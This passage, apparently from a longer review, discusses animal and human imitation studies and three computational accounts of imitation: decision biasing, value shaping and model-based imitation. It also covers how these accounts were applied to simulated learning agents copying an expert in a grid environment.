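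If scent guided the rats, they failed Galef's criterion even though they were alone, because the scent came from the demonstrator. A solo test therefore has to remove both the expert and anything the expert leaves behind. This makes no difference in Goal Cycle, where agents leave nothing on the board, but it matters in environments where experts leave tools for others to use.

### Copying an order instead of a movement

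Heyes (2024), in *Imitation*, defines imitation as copying the movement of a model's body. By that definition, an animal could learn a great deal from an expert without imitating it. In 2004, Subiaul and colleagues tested whether two rhesus macaques could learn a sequence from an expert when there was no useful movement to copy.

The monkeys had learned to touch photographs on a screen in a fixed order. The photographs changed position at random between trials, so a monkey that memorised the expert's movements would have touched the wrong photographs on the next trial. Both monkeys learned new sequences faster after watching an expert perform them than by trial and error alone. They had apparently learned something about the order of the photographs by watching.

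Shuffling the photographs tests whether a learner remembers an order or a path, a question GoalCycle3D leaves open. The monkeys also had to perform the sequence themselves after watching, so they could not succeed by following the expert from one photograph to the next.

Suppose a monkey is learning a list of four photographs on its own and never repeats an error at the same point in the list. On average, it makes 1.5 wrong touches before finding the first photograph, 1 before the second and 0.5 before the third, after which only one photograph remains. However good its memory, it makes about three errors in finding the order, which it could avoid by learning from an expert. A monkey that reliably made fewer than three errors on new lists must have obtained some information from the expert. Counting errors from the first trial onwards would therefore measure what a monkey had learned by watching,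 before its own practice could contribute much.

The monkeys were already experienced at learning lists, so the experiment does not show that they acquired this general skill from the expert. They learned the answer to a particular list, which is a form of recall. To test discovery, an experimenter would give them a new list with no demonstration and compare them with monkeys that had never watched an expert. The study also used only two monkeys, so it shows little about how common this ability is.

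### Three accounts of imitation in people

People sometimes copy others even when they see no reward for doing so. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) describes an experiment in which Bandura and colleagues let children watch an adult attack a doll without reward or punishment. These children were later more likely to be aggressive towards the doll than children who had watched no adult. The result does not show what watching the adult had changed in the children.

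*The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) compared three accounts of imitation. In each, the learner keeps an estimate $Q$ of how good each option is and usually chooses the option with the higher estimate. The accounts differ in what happens when the learner sees a demonstrator choose option $d$.

In *decision biasing*, the demonstration makes the learner more likely to choose $d$ next time, but leaves $Q$ alone. If $\pi(d)$ is the probability of choosing $d$, and $\alpha_i$ sets the strength of imitation, then

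$$\pi(d) \leftarrow \pi(d) + \alpha_i\,[1 - \pi(d)]$$

In *model-based imitation*, the learner uses the demonstrator's choices to infer how the demonstrator values the options. The learner keeps these inferred values separate from its own and lets them influence its own choices.

In *value shaping*, the demonstration changes the learner's own values, as if the learner had chosen $d$ and won a point:

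$$Q(d) \leftarrow Q(d) + \alpha_i\,[1 - Q(d)]$$

Suppose $\alpha_i$ is 0.2 and the learner has no preference between two options, both valued at 0. With simple decision biasing, one demonstration raises the probability of choosing $d$ from 0.5 to 0.6 for the next choice only. With value shaping, the value of $d$ rises to 0.2 after one demonstration, 0.36 after two and 0.49 after three, and stays there until the learner's own results or further demonstrations change it. The two accounts therefore predict different behavior after the demonstrator stops choosing.

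Najar and colleagues tested them in two experiments, with 24 and 44 participants. On each trial, a participant chose between two abstract symbols and won or lost a point. The better symbol won 70% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second. In some blocks, participants also saw a demonstrator's choices, but not the outcomes. They believed the demonstrator was another participant, but a computer generated the choices. A skilled demonstrator chose the better symbol 80% of the time, and an unskilled one 20%.

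Earlier studies had alternated one demonstration with one choice, which makes it hard to tell a passing bias from a lasting change. Najar and colleagues varied the number of consecutive demonstrations and choices. People were about as likely to copy the demonstrator on their second choice after a demonstration as on their first. Decision biasing could not reproduce this, even in a version that let successive demonstrations accumulate. Value shaping came closest to reproducing it, followed by model-based imitation.

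The researchers also fitted each account, and a baseline in which people ignored the demonstrator, to the participants' choices. The table includes their reanalysis of an earlier experiment with 302 participants.

| Experiment | Demonstrator | Best-fitting account | Estimated share of people it describes |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 24 participants | Skilled | Value shaping | 90% |
| 24 participants | Unskilled | Ignoring the demonstrator | 100% |
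| 44 participants | Skilled | Value shaping | 100% |
| 44 participants | Unskilled | Ignoring the demonstrator | 63% |
| 302 participants | Varied | Value shaping | 53% |

This is good evidence for a lasting influence on people's choices, and somewhat weaker evidence that the influence works by changing how much they value the options. The researchers acknowledge that in a single-step task, raising an option's value has the same effect as lastingly raising the probability of choosing it. They also note that people may infer a demonstrator's preferences in other situations, such as when they have no reward of their own to learn from.

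The demonstrations had little effect on how well people did. In the first experiment, participants chose the better symbol 76% of the time with a skilled demonstrator and 73% with an unskilled one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second, a skilled demonstrator raised the share of correct choices by 5 percentage points compared with learning alone, while an unskilled one lowered it by 4. In all three experiments, participants gave more weight to their own results than to the demonstrator's choices.

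People were also more selective than the GoalCycle3D agent, which followed a partner even when doing so led to penalties. Najar and colleagues proposed that people recognise a poor demonstrator, without seeing its results, by comparing its choices with their own current preferences. They then imitate it more if the choices match their preferences and less if they don't. A model with this rule fitted the first two experiments better than value shaping with a fixed strength of imitation. One weakness of the rule is that a learner with mistaken preferences would come to distrust a good demonstrator.

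Ignoring the unskilled demonstrator also wasted information. With two symbols, someone who is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 80% of the time, if the learner does the opposite. Some participants may have done this. When the researchers allowed imitation strength to be negative, value shaping became the best account of the unskilled condition in the second experiment.

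None of the three accounts describes someone learning how to find the better symbol. With value shaping, a person can keep choosing a symbol after the demonstrator has stopped, but the learned value applies only to that symbol. If the experimenter introduced two new symbols, the person would have to start again.

A more recent study, Mauter and Liljeholm's *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* (2026), casts doubt on the idea that copying works like a reward. In it, 359 people gambled online in groups of three. After each choice, participants saw what the others had chosen and what both options paid. The two options had the same average payoff, so the others' choices contained no useful information. Participants were still more likely to stay with an option that had just lost if both of the others had chosen it too.

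The researchers also showed a background colour that depended on whether the participant had won and whether the others had agreed. People came to like the colours that accompanied winning money to some extent, but there was no sign that they came to like those that accompanied agreement, as they should have if agreement were rewarding. Demonstrations could still have a lasting effect, because in the best-fitting model other people's choices changed the value of an option. The finding suggests only that this change need not involve the pleasure of a reward. Nobody in the groups was an expert, however, so people may respond differently to someone they have reason to trust.

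### Comparing the learner's values with the expert's

Researchers can read a learner's values directly in a simulation, which they cannot do with a person. Keßler and colleagues based their two copying rules on decision biasing, for learners that moved towards the expert, and value shaping, for learners that added a bonus to the expert's actions.

The value-shaping learners matched the expert's performance in training and maintained it through the ten test episodes without the expert, whether or not they built a map of the board. Only the decision-biasing learners without a map collapsed in performance once they were alone. A lasting change in values can therefore preserve performance when a temporary bias does not, as the human experiments would suggest. But the decision-biasing learners with a map ended up ahead of the value-shaping ones, so a temporary influence on where a learner goes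 can also have lasting effects on what it knows.

To measure this knowledge, Keßler and colleagues compared how each learner's values ranked the possible moves with how the expert's did. For learners with a map, they also compared beliefs about where each move would lead. Some resemblance was inevitable because all the learners explored the same board as the expert, so the researchers used learners that had trained alone as a baseline. Of the four kinds of copier, all but decision biasing without a map had values closer to the expert's than the baseline. Both kinds with a map also had beliefs closer to the expert's, and the two copying rules worked about equally well. The resemblance was strongest near the rewards, where the expert's knowledge mattered most.

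The learners came to share the expert's beliefs by visiting many of the same places, although they never received those beliefs or tried to infer them. Comparing the learners' beliefs with the expert's is therefore a useful addition to a solo score, which measures whether a learner succeeds but not whether it knows what the expert knows.

The researchers made the comparison only at the end of each run, after ten episodes without the expert. A learner with a better start may have come to resemble the expert partly through its own exploration during those episodes. Also measuring the resemblance when the expert left would show how much of it was already there.
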